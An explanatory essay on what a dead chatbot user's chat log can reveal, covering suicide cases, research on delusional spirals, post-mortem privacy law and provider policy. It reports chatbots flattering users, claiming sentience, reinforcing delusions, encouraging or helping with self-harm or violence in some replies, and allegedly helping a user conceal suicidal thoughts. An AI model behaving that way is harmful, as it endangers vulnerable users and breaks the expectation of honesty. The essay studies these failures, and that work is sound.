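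NPR also showed the log to Ursula Whiteside, a psychologist who runs a non-profit for people with suicidal thoughts. She thought ChatGPT responded to what Sophie asked for but not to the state she was in, and that it did not recognize her shame or explore why she would not talk to her therapist. Whiteside has no obvious stake in the case, but she read the chats knowing how it had ended, which makes warning signs easier to see.

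### What a log adds to a psychological autopsy

A psychological autopsy reconstructs a dead person's state of mind from records and interviews. Investigators use it mainly when they cannot tell whether a death was suicide, accident or homicide. According to *Psychological autopsy studies of physician and nurse suicide*, the method began in Los Angeles, where the county's chief medical examiner asked Edwin Shneidman and two colleagues at the Suicide Prevention Center to help determine the mode of death.

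Interviews are the weak point when investigators reconstruct the time before a death. *The epistemology of death* (Kaya, Erdem and colleagues, 2026) points out that relatives reinterpret what they saw once they know the outcome, and that grief and guilt affect their accounts. Relatives also remember the last days better than the months before, and some witnesses refuse to take part.

The user writes the chat log before death, so it can record thoughts that no one else knew about. Sophie Rottenberg's family, friend and therapist would have described a depressed young woman who was getting help, but none of them could have told an interviewer that she was thinking of suicide.

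A log also shows when messages were sent. *Tell Everyone* (Cole, 2026) tells the story of Austin Gordon, who died by suicide in 2025 at 40, drawing partly on his mother's complaint against OpenAI. On Valentine's Day 2024, Gordon told ChatGPT that he loved it, to see what it would reply, and it answered that it appreciated him. By 2025 it was answering "I love you too". His former partner could hardly have dated that change from memory, since Gordon used to put his phone face down when they were together.

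But OpenAI had released a new model, GPT-4o, between those two exchanges, and later found that it flattered users too much. The log therefore records a change in the software as well as any change in the man. Telling the two changes apart requires OpenAI's release history and probably an expert.

The whole sequence of conversations usually matters more than the last day's. *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination* argues that risk tends to build over days or weeks and rarely appears at a single tipping point. Kaya and colleagues add that a person's mood can seem to improve just as the danger grows. If the sister in the example read only her brother's final week of conversations, an apparent improvement in his mood could easily give her false comfort.

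The logs contain the chatbot's replies, which no interview could recover. They are most useful where investigators can check them against other evidence. Cara (2026) reports in *Seattle Woman Died After Following ChatGPT's Medical Advice* that Bowen Wan probably died of uncontrolled seizures, so doctors can compare the dates of any advice about her epilepsy drug with her medical records.

The chat text shows some safeguards, such as refusals and referrals to a crisis line, but not others. The Raine family's lawsuit alleges that OpenAI's systems detected how serious Adam's conversations were but did not end them, according to Fortune (2025). Even a flagged chat may go unread. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny team that cannot keep up with the disturbing messages it has to review. A copy of the chats from a laptop is unlikely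 to include automatic flags or reviewers' notes, so a family that wants to know whether the company noticed would probably need legal discovery.

### Studies of real logs

Until recently, most researchers who wrote about chatbots and mental illness had not seen the conversations. One team reviewed psychiatrists' notes and found 38 patients whom a chatbot might have harmed, but did not analyse what the chatbot had written. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) is based on the logs of 19 people whose chatbot use had harmed them, according to the users or their families. One of the 19 had died by suicide.

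The participants came through an online survey, journalists and the Human Line Project, a support organization. Their logs held 391,562 messages in 4,761 conversations, most of them with GPT-4o. The researchers defined 28 things that a user or chatbot might do, such as expressing suicidal thoughts or claiming to be sentient, and used a Google model to search every message for them. On a sample of 560, the model's labels matched the majority judgment of human readers 77.9% of the time. Two researchers then read every message that the model had marked as suicidal or violent.

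Users showed delusional thinking in 15.5% of their messages, and the chatbots presented themselves as sentient in 21.2% of theirs. The researchers confirmed 69 messages that expressed suicidal thoughts and 82 that expressed violent ones. The table shows how often each kind of reply followed. The columns add up to more than 100% because a chatbot could respond in more than one way.

| What the chatbot did | After suicidal thoughts | After violent thoughts |
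|---|---|---|
| Acknowledged the user's feelings | 66.2% | 59.6% |
| Discouraged harm | 56.4% | 16.7% |
| Encouraged or helped with harm | 9.9% | 33.3% |

These rates are alarming but based on small numbers. The 9.9% is about seven cases, and a few users may account for most of the 69 messages. The paper gives two rates for encouraging violence, 33.3% in one place and 17% in another. The sample also cannot show how often such replies occur among ordinary users, because the researchers recruited people who had come to harm and left out logs with no sign of delusion.

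In *DelusionEval* (Moore, Mock and colleagues, 2026), the team then tested newer models on 589 stretches of real conversation from 18 users in the same collection. They gave each model a conversation up to one of the user's messages, let it write the next reply, and had another model score the result. GPT-5.4, which OpenAI has since replaced, reinforced delusions or claimed sentience in 15.6% of its replies, compared with 86.2% in the original transcripts.

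Part of that improvement is because the researchers picked stretches of conversation that contained harmful replies, so almost any second attempt would look better. GPT-4o, which had written most of the original replies, scored 50.3% when they ran it again.

When a user expressed suicidal thoughts, chatbots failed to discourage self-harm 30.0% of the time, and this rose to 41.1% when researchers added 350 earlier messages to the conversation. Tests that use short excerpts therefore tend to miss part of the risk.

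Researchers without access to logs have to use what lawyers publish. *YES! YES! I absolutely love this insight!* (2026) analyses passages quoted in lawsuits over deaths and finds that ChatGPT wrote variously like a supportive friend, a therapist, a poet and an online groomer. Assurances such as "I'm here" recur in all the chats it examines. But lawyers choose passages to prove harm, so the study can describe the worst replies in these cases but cannot show how many unremarkable ones came between them.

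Nobody outside the companies can say how common such cases are. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported harms. After removing duplicates and general warnings, it found one individual suicide in 2024 and three cases of suicide, murder-suicide or self-harm in 2025. This is certainly an undercount, since lawsuits alone have described more. OpenAI estimated in 2025 that 0.15% of users have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent in a given week, which NPR calculates is more than 1.35 million people. Almost all of them survive, so this figure does not measure deaths.

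Some people in that group may be alive partly because of a chatbot. Speaking of Suicide's *Chatbots and Suicide* (2025) cites a study in which 3% of participants reported, without being asked, that a chatbot had stopped them from attempting suicide. Researchers cannot easily check these self-reports, but a study that looked only at dead users' logs would miss all such cases.

### What a log leaves out

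The conversations a reader most needs may be missing from the log. People who are hiding their distress have more reason than most to delete conversations or use temporary chats, and OpenAI ordinarily erases both within 30 days.

A user may also have another account, or use another chatbot. Holly Wilcox, who directs a suicide prevention centre at Johns Hopkins, told NPR that this limits OpenAI's Trusted Contact feature, because a user can switch to an account with no contact set up. Relatives who find one account may have no reason to suspect a second. The Tumbler Ridge shooter opened a second account after OpenAI closed her first. Moore and colleagues warn that the logs in their study often do not cover a user's whole history.

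Often nobody can tell which model wrote the replies, either. The researchers could not identify it for nine of their 19 participants. Even when the model is known, the company may have withdrawn that version before an expert tries to recreate a conversation. The rerun of GPT-4o shows how much a second attempt can differ from the original. ChatGPT also draws on its memory of the user, which an expert with a fresh account would not have.

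Readers can also mistake something invented for a sincere statement. The Google model marked 133 messages as violent, but after reading each one, the researchers accepted only 82. It did better on suicidal thoughts, where they accepted 69 of 81. Fiction and roleplay caused some of the errors. A relative who opens a log at random could make the same mistake with a scene from a dead brother's unfinished crime novel, and would have far more reason than a researcher to be upset by it.

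Finally, a chat log doesn't directly record what the user did outside the chat. ChatGPT gave Sophie Rottenberg the number of a crisis line, but it is unclear whether she ever called it. Phone records might show whether she did, which is one reason to treat the chats as one source among several.

### From a harmful reply to a cause of death

Reiley makes two claims, that ChatGPT failed her daughter Sophie and that Sophie might otherwise have lived. The log is strong evidence for the first. The second depends on what Sophie would have done without a chatbot, which the log cannot show. She might have confided in her best friend, but her mother now thinks she was ashamed of falling apart, so she might have told nobody.

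Heavy use is hard to interpret because a crisis may itself lead a person to use a chatbot more often. In the study of 19 users, conversations continued for more than twice as long after a message that expressed romantic interest. The researchers do not claim that romance prolonged the conversations, because people who were already attached to a chatbot would both write such messages and stay longer. Kaya and colleagues warn investigators against inferring a psychological cause from a correlation in digital records.

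Some deaths involve a shorter causal chain. If a chatbot advises someone to stop taking a drug, and the person stops and then dies of the condition it controlled, medical evidence can support most of the steps. But when a chatbot reinforces someone's isolation, each step depends on a judgement about the person's state of mind.

A court can reach a verdict without scientific proof. In a California civil case, a jury would ask whether the chatbot was more likely than not a substantial factor in the death, and one log and some expert testimony could be enough for it to say yes. The verdict would decide who pays damages, but it would give researchers little evidence about the risk to other users.

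Reiley has also asked ChatGPT for its opinion. According to Giacomazzo, she uploaded the manuscript of her book about Sophie, and the chatbot replied that it had done wrong and that an apology was warranted, but that its failures did not prove it had caused the death. That distinction is sound, but the admission is not evidence, because the chatbot had only one side's account, chatbots tend to agree with their users, and the version that answered in 2026 was presumably not the one Sophie had used.

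### Should researchers get dead users' chats?

In an October 2026 interview, Vanity Fair editor Mark Guiducci asked Sam Altman whether he knew who Reiley was. Altman did not. An OpenAI publicist tried to change the subject, but Altman went on to ask aloud whether the company should release people's private data from their hardest moments to researchers, and concluded "not without their consent", according to TMZ's *Sam Altman Confronted About ChatGPT Helping 29-Year-Old Woman Edit Her Suicide Notes* (2026). He also said that experts "aren't sure what to do".

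Reiley replied in the same magazine on 9 October, calling the privacy argument "a little rich" from an industry that earns money from personal information. She wrote that researchers had been clear that they needed "user data and chatbot interactions". According to TMZ's *Sam Altman Ripped By Suicide Victim's Mother* (2026), she said she would gladly hand over Sophie's log if it helped researchers learn what moves a person from vague thoughts of suicide to acting on them.

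Altman's principle is reasonable. The chats are intimate, and Sophie's prompt told Harry to keep everything private. That instruction deserves some weight, although she may have copied the words from Reddit without much thought, and giving it to a chatbot is not the same as deciding whether her chats could be used for research after her death.

The dead cannot consent, and OpenAI has no setting that lets users consent before they die, so in practice his answer is a refusal. OpenAI accepts weaker permission for its own purposes, since it may train models on personal chats unless the user opts out. This inconsistency doesn't prove that researchers should get the logs, but it makes consent look less like a fixed principle. If experts are unsure what to do, that is a reason to let them see more evidence.

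Reiley is right that researchers lack access to logs. OpenAI supported the study of 19 users with computing credits and a gift, but the team still had to ask for volunteers to get the logs. Reiley doesn't need Altman's permission to share Sophie's logs, though, because she has a copy, and the federal law on stored messages restricts providers, not a mother who holds a copy. Moore and colleagues accepted logs from families.

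Only OpenAI can supply the logs of people whose relatives have no copy, and large numbers of logs for comparison. The comparison matters most for Reiley's question, which is what separates people who act on suicidal thoughts from people who do not. Researchers would need logs from both groups, and the second group is mostly alive and able to consent, so dead users' logs would be only half of such a study. Someone would also have to identify those logs, since OpenAI usually cannot tell that an inactive account belongs to someone who has died.

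Letting users donate their chats while they are alive would meet Altman's condition. A user could agree in the account settings to let researchers study the chats after death, and could withdraw at any time. This would not cover people who have already died, and building a useful collection would take years. The people who agreed would probably also differ from those who refused, since someone who hides suicidal thoughts from a therapist may not want researchers to read about them.

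Consent from the estate could work sooner, but the personal representative would first have to satisfy the state rules on message contents. Passing the log to researchers might also breach the representative's duty of confidentiality unless the will allows it. Relying on families would also bias the sample, because parents who blame the chatbot have a strong reason to donate and relatives who look bad in the log have a strong reason to refuse.

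Controlled access means that researchers analyse the logs on a secure system and take away only their results. Moore and colleagues recommend that companies share anonymized records of harmful and borderline cases through secure repositories. Their later work suggests that anonymizing the records will not be enough. For *DelusionEval*, they removed names with software, and eight people then checked stretches of up to 20 messages by hand. They concluded that they could not reliably do this for longer stretches, and did not release them. But the models' replies got worse with the longer histories, so researchers most need the data that nobody can safely publish. This is a strong argument for controlled access.

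Controlled access could also operate without individual consent, so someone would have to be responsible for how researchers treat the dead. Kaya and colleagues call for "post-mortem data stewardship" that goes beyond consent. OpenAI would be a poor steward because it would have an interest in the findings and could favor friendly researchers. A university or public health agency would be more credible, but if the Stored Communications Act covers chatbots, OpenAI could not simply hand either one the text. It could still run outside researchers' analysis on its own computers and return only the counts, if someone independent could check that it had included all the logs.

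## What privacy do the dead, and the people they wrote about, have?

When Altman said that researchers should not have people's private chats without their consent, he assumed that dead users still have privacy to protect. Lawyers and philosophers disagree about whether they do. *Protecting Post-Mortem Privacy* (Edwards and Harbinja, 2013) defines post-mortem privacy as a person's right to preserve and control what becomes of their reputation, dignity, integrity, secrets or memory after death. Courts in English-speaking countries have mostly denied that such a right exists. In 1895 New York's highest court ruled that a woman's right of privacy, whatever it had been, ended when she died. According to *Postmortem Privacy* (Allen and Rothman, 2024), American judges and textbooks have repeated that rule ever since, but it has many exceptions.

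The reason for protecting a chat log affects how far the protection goes. A company might keep a dead man's log from his sister to protect him, to protect their mother, whom he wrote about, or to reassure living users that their own chats are safe.

### Only the living can suffer

The Greek philosopher Epicurus held that death cannot harm the person who dies, because it ends all sensation. James Stacey Taylor, who defends a modern version of this view, concludes that nobody can harm or wrong the dead, according to Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Death, Posthumous Harm, and Bioethics*. If he is right, the sister neither harms nor wrongs her brother by reading his chats. Heathwood (2025), in *Posthumous Harm*, calls one argument for this view the problem of the missing subject. The argument is that harm needs someone to suffer it, and a dead person no longer exists.

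Allen and Rothman similarly consider the interests of the dead a weak basis for legal privacy rights, and rely mainly on the interests of the living, including relatives. After Vincent Foster, a White House lawyer, killed himself in 1993, Allan Favish requested photographs of the scene under the Freedom of Information Act. In 2004 the US Supreme Court refused to order their release because of the family's own privacy rather than Foster's.

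This approach works well when a family wants to keep strangers out. It is less useful when relatives disagree, because the sister and the mother are both grieving survivors. It also seems to leave some people with no protection. If OpenAI published the chats of a man who had no family or friends, most people would say the company had wronged him.

Someone who thinks that only the living have interests can still explain that reaction. Heathwood points out that we might have reason to respect a dead man's wish for cremation because we promised to, or because he had a right to decide, even if burial would not harm him. OpenAI's privacy policy is a kind of promise. Breaking it would also make living users worry about what the company might do with their own chats.

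### Wishes that outlast a person

Other philosophers think people can be harmed without feeling it. Thomas Nagel described a man whose friends betray him and mock him behind his back but are polite to his face. He never finds out, yet his life seems worse for it. Joel Feinberg and George Pitcher argued that events after death can be bad for a person in the same way, because they can defeat interests or desires the person had in life.

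David Boonin has turned this idea into a stepwise argument, which Nwabueze and White (2026), in *Privacy law and the dead*, apply to privacy:

1. An act can harm a living person without affecting anything they consciously experience.
2. If so, frustrating a person's desires is one way of harming them.
3. People have desires about what happens after they die, and others can frustrate those desires then.
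4. An act can therefore harm a person even if it takes place after their death.

Nwabueze and White want English law to allow privacy claims on behalf of the dead, separate from any claim by relatives. They compare two cases in which someone secretly photographs a naked person in bed and posts the pictures online. The person is asleep in one case and dead in the other. They argue that the harm is much the same, so the law should protect both.

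It is difficult to say when the harm occurs. If the brother died in January and his sister opened the log in March, he did not exist in March, and she could not have changed his life in the previous year. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Pitcher argues that the later event makes it true that the person held a wish that others would frustrate, without altering the past. On this view, the brother was worse off while he held the wish, although nobody could have known it then.

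David Velleman objects that a person's well-being at a given time is a fact about that time, not about the future. Other critics say that a desire stops mattering once nobody has it. Derek Parfit replied that some desires do not depend on our continuing to have them. A mother who wants her child to be happy wants the child to be happy even after she dies.

Even if Boonin is right, his argument protects a log only if the user had a wish about who would read it. The brother may never have thought about that. He may also have had conflicting wishes, such as wanting his sister to understand him and his mother never to find out about his debts. A survivor's need can also outweigh the user's wish.

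### Privacy as a choice, like a will

Harbinja (2017), in *Post-mortem privacy 2.0*, bases her argument on autonomy, a person's ability to run their own life. She argues that because much of what people leave online is personal information, they should be able to decide what happens to it after death, just as a will lets them control their property, and that their choice should take priority over the wishes of families and companies. Critics object that legal personality ends at death, but Harbinja answers that wills are already an exception. Some also say that the dead cannot be harmed, and she replies that by the same reasoning people would have no reason to care who inherits their house.

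Allen and Rothman doubt that the law can respect the autonomy of the dead in this way. Nobody can know what a dead person would have chosen about events after their death, and relatives who speak for them may have motives of their own. A choice can also become outdated as technology changes. Someone who decided in 2023 to leave his ChatGPT history to his sister might have been thinking of a few recipes, but by the time he died it might have held years of private conversations.

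Wills can become outdated too, and the law generally enforces them anyway. The comparison is less helpful for people who leave no instructions, because they made no choice that the law could enforce.

The law has also been less willing to enforce personal wishes than gifts of property. Edwards and Harbinja cite organ donation in the United Kingdom, where by 2013 families had overridden the dead person's wish to donate in about 45% of cases. Scotland had already changed its law to put the donor's wish first, but Edwards and Harbinja attribute this mainly to the shortage of organs. They also note that Franz Kafka told his friend Max Brod to burn his writings unread, but Brod published *The Trial* instead.

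Edwards and Harbinja distinguish between keeping secrets and controlling an image, and think the law is much more likely to protect control of an image. The actor Robin Williams, for instance, barred the use of his name and likeness for 25 years after his death. A chat log is mostly private material and has little to do with a public image, so its author needs protection for secrets, which the law has been slowest to give.

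### Would living users write less freely?

A company can also protect the privacy of the dead for the sake of the living. Allen and Rothman use the term "future-decedents" for living people who care how others will treat them after they die. A patient who expects relatives to read their medical file after their death may tell the doctor less. This argument avoids the problem that the dead no longer exist to be harmed, because the people who benefit are alive. It also covers people with no relatives.

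The Supreme Court relied on similar reasoning in *Swidler & Berlin v. United States* (1998), which also arose from Foster's death. Nine days before he died, Foster met a lawyer, James Hamilton, who took notes. Kenneth Starr, the independent counsel investigating the Clinton White House, wanted the notes for a criminal inquiry. The court ruled by six votes to three that lawyer-client privilege, which keeps such conversations out of evidence, had survived Foster's death. Chief Justice Rehnquist reasoned that clients, who may fear for their reputation or their family, speak more frankly if they know their lawyer will stay silent even after they die. Justice O'Connor, dissenting, thought a court should sometimes be able to use a dead client's words, for example to clear an innocent defendant.

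The majority had little evidence about how clients behave. The argument is even weaker for chatbots, since someone asking about a rash is unlikely to be thinking about their executor. But some users do have strong reasons to hold back, such as those who are thinking about death because they are terminally ill or considering suicide, and those hiding an affair from the spouse who would settle their estate.

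It is also unclear whether frankness with a chatbot deserves the same protection. People need to be honest with lawyers and doctors to get competent help. If Laura Reiley is right that ChatGPT helped her daughter hide her suicidal thoughts, a guarantee of lasting secrecy might make such concealment easier. But some users say a chatbot stopped them from attempting suicide, and they might have written less if they had expected their parents to read their conversations.

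Users can react only to disclosures they hear about, so the planned sale of Character.AI's chat histories has probably made people more cautious than a sister privately reading her brother's log would.

### The case for heirs

Families have long inherited diaries and letters, and often read them. Edwards and Harbinja acknowledge the argument that such papers can be as private as any email. The German judges who gave the dead girl's parents access to her Facebook account made the same comparison.

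Edwards and Harbinja reply that digital records are different. Ordinary people used to leave a few letters and photographs, but now they leave large archives that a company controls and anyone with access can copy. Someone with compromising letters could burn them or ask a trusted executor to do it. In their hypothetical example, loosely based on the Ellsworth case, a US marine's widow obtains his emails through a court. She learns that he was having an affair with a fellow soldier, and some of the messages say that his wife must never know.

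Part of this reply doesn't fit chatbots well. A chat log is closer to a diary than to the marine's emails in that its author can usually delete the only full copy. But unlike a diarist, a ChatGPT user wants an answer and creates the record only as a by-product, so a user who dies suddenly may never have decided to keep it.

Inheritance also gives the sister less access than it seems to, because OpenAI holds her brother's log. A family can read a diary it finds in a drawer, but the log is more like a diary in a bank's safe-deposit box, which the bank would normally open for an executor but not for a sister.

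Respecting the dead does not have to mean denying their heirs access to their messages. In 1971 Germany's Federal Constitutional Court ruled that the state must protect a person's dignity even after death, in a dispute over *Mephisto*, a novel whose main character resembled a dead actor. But in the 2018 Facebook case, the Federal Court of Justice held that the girl's surviving personality rights did not bar her parents from her account. The actor's son was trying to protect his father from a public portrayal, whereas the parents only wanted to read their daughter's messages themselves.

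### Medical records and lawyers' notes

US law already has rules for two kinds of record that contain confidences. The privacy rule of the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA) requires hospitals, doctors and insurers to protect a patient's records for 50 years after death. The US health department chose 50 years, roughly two generations, with surviving relatives in mind.

But the personal representative can generally see the records without showing that the patient would have agreed. Relatives who helped with the patient's care may receive information relevant to that help, unless the patient had objected. The sister, who did not know that anything was wrong, would probably not qualify.

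Lawyer-client privilege does not shut out the estate either, because in most states a personal representative can waive it on the dead client's behalf. The privilege kept the notes in Foster's case from a prosecutor, but it did not bar his own executor from seeing them.

| Record | Who can read it after a death in the US | How a chat log differs |
|---|---|---|
| Diary kept at home | Whoever inherits it and, in practice, whoever finds it | A company holds it |
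| Medical record | The personal representative; relatives who helped with care, in part | HIPAA does not cover an ordinary ChatGPT account |
| Therapist's separate notes on sessions | The personal representative has no right to them under HIPAA | It records the whole conversation, and no therapist decides what to release |
| Lawyer's notes | Prosecutors and opponents generally cannot; the personal representative can usually waive the privilege | The company owes no lawyer's duty of confidence |

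HIPAA's strictest privacy rule covers the notes a therapist keeps separately. Someone who used ChatGPT as a therapist, as Sophie Rottenberg did, might reasonably want the same protection for their conversations. But the rule protects a professional's private analysis, not a transcript, and a therapist can judge whether a family should see the notes.

A chat log as a whole fits none of these categories. It may contain a medical question, a draft letter to a landlord and a hundred requests for help with code. Most of it is closest to a diary held by a company, and that comparison favours access by the personal representative but not by every relative. Some passages deserve more care, but someone would first have to find them in the log.

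A Florida case shows how the dead person's privacy can help a survivor. When a widow, Mrs Weaver, wanted to sue a doctor over her husband's death, state law required her to let the defence interview his other doctors in secret. In 2017 the Florida Supreme Court ruled that her husband's constitutional right to privacy had not ended with his death, and that it covered information that existed while he was alive. Nwabueze and White see the ruling as support for their theory. A chat log would consist almost entirely of such information. However, the court was applying Florida's constitution to a state law, and did not decide what a company must do with its customers' data.

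Privacy after death usually has limits. Smolensky's *Rights of the Dead* (2009) finds that American law limits the rights of the dead according to how important they are, how much time has passed and whether they conflict with the living. Pareja's *A Proposed Framework for Privacy Rights After Death* (2025) reports that Allen and Rothman would also limit these rights, possibly by excluding claims made for money.

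### Altman's proposed AI privilege

In June 2025, after the newspapers suing OpenAI asked a court to stop it deleting users' chats, Altman proposed a new legal protection. According to TechRadar's *Sam Altman says AI chats should be as private*, he wrote that society might need "something like 'AI privilege'", and that talking to an AI should be like talking to a lawyer or a doctor. He did not say what should happen when the user dies.

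Who holds the privilege would matter a great deal to families. A privilege modeled on lawyer-client privilege would belong to the user, so the personal representative could usually waive it. It would protect the brother's chats from his landlord or a newspaper, but his estate could still choose to use them. If the privilege belonged to OpenAI, the company could use it to keep evidence from the families suing it.

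Existing privileges also have exceptions for lawsuits like these. In California, a family that sues over a patient's death and makes the patient's mental condition an issue cannot keep the patient's relevant conversations with a psychotherapist out of the case. A lawyer accused of failing a client cannot use the privilege to hide what the two of them discussed. A privilege with similar exceptions would not have stopped the Raines from using their son's chats against OpenAI.

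Lawyers and doctors also accept duties in return for this protection. A lawyer could not use clients' confidences to develop a product for other customers, as OpenAI may when it trains models on users' chats. Altman's comparison would be stronger if OpenAI accepted similar duties. Without them, the privilege could protect the company from outsiders while it kept using the chats itself.

### The people in the chats

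The brother's former girlfriend is alive, so the questions about the privacy of the dead do not apply to her. In the European Union, the GDPR could still protect what he typed about her. US law protects her less. In 1995 a federal appeals court let a man pursue a constitutional privacy claim against a county over the release of his dead wife's diary, because the released passages concerned him. But such claims generally do not work against private companies.

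Edwards and Harbinja discuss the psychologist Elaine Kasket's idea of "relationship privacy", which would give friends who helped build a dead person's Facebook profile some say in its future. The former girlfriend's complaint is different, because she contributed nothing to the chats. The log contains only his account of their relationship, along with replies from a chatbot that may have agreed with him too readily, and she has no chance to correct it.

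The harm to people a dead user wrote about depends on what the reader does with the conversations. If a dead man's sister reads that he thought his girlfriend was cruel and keeps it to herself, she learns roughly what she might have found in a diary. If she posts the passage online, she exposes a living person to strangers. The people written about therefore have a stronger case for limiting what readers may publish than for stopping relatives from reading at all.

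Their interest may also last longer than the brother's. If the girlfriend is 30, she might live with the consequences for another 60 years. A rule that protected the log for 50 years after his death could end while she was still alive.

The chats probably mention the sister too. Her brother may have told ChatGPT things about her that he chose not to tell her, and she can no longer ask him what he meant or apologize. She might still prefer to know. If she lived in the European Union, she could argue that passages about her are her personal data and ask OpenAI for them, although the company might say it could not reliably identify her in someone else's conversations.

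The conflict is more serious when the person asking for the log is someone the user feared. A woman might have asked a chatbot how to leave her violent husband, and he would often be first in line to administer her estate. HIPAA lets a hospital refuse to recognize someone as a patient's representative if it reasonably believes that the person abused the patient and that refusing is in the patient's best interests. RUFADAA has no equivalent rule for providers, though a court can refuse to appoint the husband or can limit what he sees. But the court would have to know about the violence, and the best evidence of it might be in the log.

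### What people say they want

van Kempen and colleagues summarize three surveys on data after death:

| Who took part | What the researchers asked about | What they found |
|---|---|---|
| 1,020 Australians | Managing and sharing a person's data after death | Most wanted some control |
| 2,749 people in Japan | Interactive digital versions of the dead | Many preferred deletion; about 20% would allow commercial use if paid while alive |
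| 165 people in Dublin, in 2023 | A "data donor card" for giving data away after death | Most thought that data remains personal after death |

The Dublin answers conflict with the GDPR, which covers only the living, but 165 people in one city cannot represent a country. The Japanese survey is much larger, but it was about digital imitations of the dead, and someone who dislikes those may not mind a sister reading old chats. Van Kempen and colleagues report no answers about chatbot conversations from any of the three.

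These surveys can show a legislator or company that many people care about their data after death and want different things done with it. That is evidence against assuming that everyone wants the family to have everything, or that everyone wants it all erased. It is not evidence of what one man wanted, and it cannot show whether going against his wishes would harm him. A majority of users also cannot consent on behalf of the people they wrote about.

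People's actions also differ from their stated wishes. Van Kempen and colleagues report that most people start to think about their digital legacy only after an emotional event, such as the death of someone close. Edwards and Harbinja expected that many users would never open Google's settings for inactive accounts, and few people in France have left the instructions that French law allows. If most Australians want control but few users choose a setting, failing to choose one does not show that they are happy with the default.

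People's answers may also depend on whose data they have in mind. Someone may want their own chats deleted and still want to read their brother's, but van Kempen and colleagues report no survey that asked the same people about both.

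## What should a provider's policy on death contain?

None of the chatbot providers discussed so far has published a full policy on a dead user's chat log. Several people have drafted parts of one, though, and older internet companies have rules that a provider could borrow.

The closest proposal is *Towards Post-mortem Data Management Principles for Generative AI* (Van Kempen, Jarin and Georgiou, 2025), which sets out three principles. Users should be able to have their data deleted after death, along with its influence on AI models. They should be able to leave the data to their heirs instead. If they donate it for research or another public purpose, the recipient should keep to the agreed terms.

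The European Law Institute's *ELI Approves Groundbreaking Model Rules on Succession and Access to Digital Remains* (2026) describes rules that the law reform body's members approved in July. Assets with economic value would pass to heirs in the ordinary way, and personal material would fall under a separate right of access with privacy safeguards. The rules would bind no one until legislatures enacted them. According to the institute, they would then override a provider's contract with the dead user.

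### Asking users while they are alive

Few users will leave instructions unless the provider asks for them. A survey of 1,766 British adults, reported in *Digital remains and post-mortem privacy in the UK* (2025), found that people wanted control over what they leave online but mostly did not know about the existing tools or use them.

If a provider asks users at sign-up who may read their conversations after they die, it will reach everybody, but new users don't yet know what those conversations will contain. It would be better to ask after a few months of regular use and repeat the question once a year, which would also let people remove a former partner. The provider should never raise the subject during a conversation about illness or suicide.

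A provider should ask users more than a single yes-or-no question about access to their conversations after death. Edina Harbinja, who co-leads the European Law Institute project, found that most people would allow different levels of access to different accounts, and would give access to people they trust, who are not always their heirs (Green, in *Who owns our digital afterlife?*). A chatbot provider could ask who may read the log, which parts they may read, and whether to delete the rest. In most US states, the answers would override conflicting instructions in a will.

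The locked chats mentioned earlier already give OpenAI a hint of a user's wishes. Tronco (2026), in *ChatGPT now lets you lock private chats with a PIN*, reports that locking a chat does not change how OpenAI stores it or uses it for training. A user who locks a chat may want to hide it from their family forever, or only from a colleague who borrows their laptop. OpenAI could ask users, when they lock a chat, whether it should stay closed after their death.

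### If the user said nothing

Most users will probably not choose what happens to their conversations after they die, so the default matters more than any setting the provider offers. By default, the provider could delete the log, keep it locked, release it to the estate, or release it only by court order.

A user can reasonably choose to have their conversations deleted after death. *What Could Happen To Your Google Accounts After You Die?* (Kenney, 2026) describes how Google lets people choose deletion in advance, to take effect after a set period of inactivity. But deletion is a poor default because it can destroy evidence before the family knows the account exists. An inactivity timer also cannot distinguish a dead user from one in a coma or in prison.

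Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, keeps a dead user's account data as long as the account is open, unless a personal representative decides to delete it, according to its support page (Mozilla). This gives a family time to find the account and settle any disagreements. But a chatbot provider that sets no end date will accumulate the private conversations of more and more dead people, which hackers could steal or the company could sell if it went bankrupt.

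The technology industry opposes releasing messages to the estate by default, and its objections shaped the 2015 US model act. *Protecting our digital and private afterlife*, published by NetChoice, a trade association for internet companies, adds that people assume nobody else will ever see what they store online. This argument suits companies that would rather not process families' requests, but it is probably true of most chat logs.

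Harbinja prefers the opposite default, and told Green that heirs should have access to personal material if the dead person made no decision about it. But she does not regard the material as property, because trading in it would be like trading in a person. Her view conflicts with the Irvine proposal, which would let heirs receive the data's monetary value without seeing the data. Paying heirs for a chat log seems a bad idea, because it would give them a reason to favour whichever use paid best.

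Requiring a court order in every case lets a judge weigh the family's reasons against the user's privacy. But it is slow, and a family that can't afford a lawyer would in practice get nothing. A provider can reduce these problems by agreeing in advance not to contest certain requests, such as those for receipts or account numbers that an executor needs.

An American provider that wanted to allow access by default might also need lawful consent under the Stored Communications Act. It could ask the personal representative for consent, as in the Massachusetts case, or write consent into its terms of service. Hardly anybody reads those terms, though, so it would be a stretch to call that consent.

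### Proof of death, and a hold on deletion

Before releasing anything, the provider has to establish that the user is dead and that the person asking has authority. Mozilla asks for a death certificate and the document that appoints the representative, and it may check that both are genuine. Its policy also covers incapacitated users, so it accepts a power of attorney, but a power of attorney normally ends at death.

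Mozilla tells relatives who know the password, or control the registered email address, that they can use the account. That is humane, and for a browser account it probably does little harm. But someone using a dead person's chatbot account can add to the conversations as well as read them. A 2026 paper for the OpenID Foundation, which writes technical standards for signing in to websites, distinguishes posing as a user from acting on the user's behalf (Flanagan, Kiser and Saxe, *The Unfinished Digital Estate*). The provider should give the representative a separate, read-only login in their own name and record what they open.

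Death records can be wrong. Flanagan and colleagues mention faked deaths and death notices that an authority later withdraws. A waiting period protects a living user from both. The ChatGPT user who wrote *In-Memoriam / Legacy Draft Access for Deceased Users* suggested 90 days after confirmation of the death. Thirty days would probably be enough if the provider used them to try to reach the user at every email address and phone number on the account.

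A hold on deletion needs much less proof than a release of the conversations, because it doesn't reveal them to anyone. Any credible report of a death should trigger a hold, whether it comes from a coroner, a sister or a landlord. The provider should then stop deleting any of the user's data, suspend its inactivity rule and stop rewriting the memory summary. It should also save records the user never saw, such as safety flags, reviewers' notes and which version of the model wrote each reply.

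During a hold, OpenAI should block PIN resets for ChatGPT's locked chats. OpenAI's *Using locked chats in ChatGPT* warns that resetting the account's PIN permanently deletes all locked conversations, and that Support cannot recover them. A relative who clicked "reset" while trying to get in could delete the conversations they were looking for.

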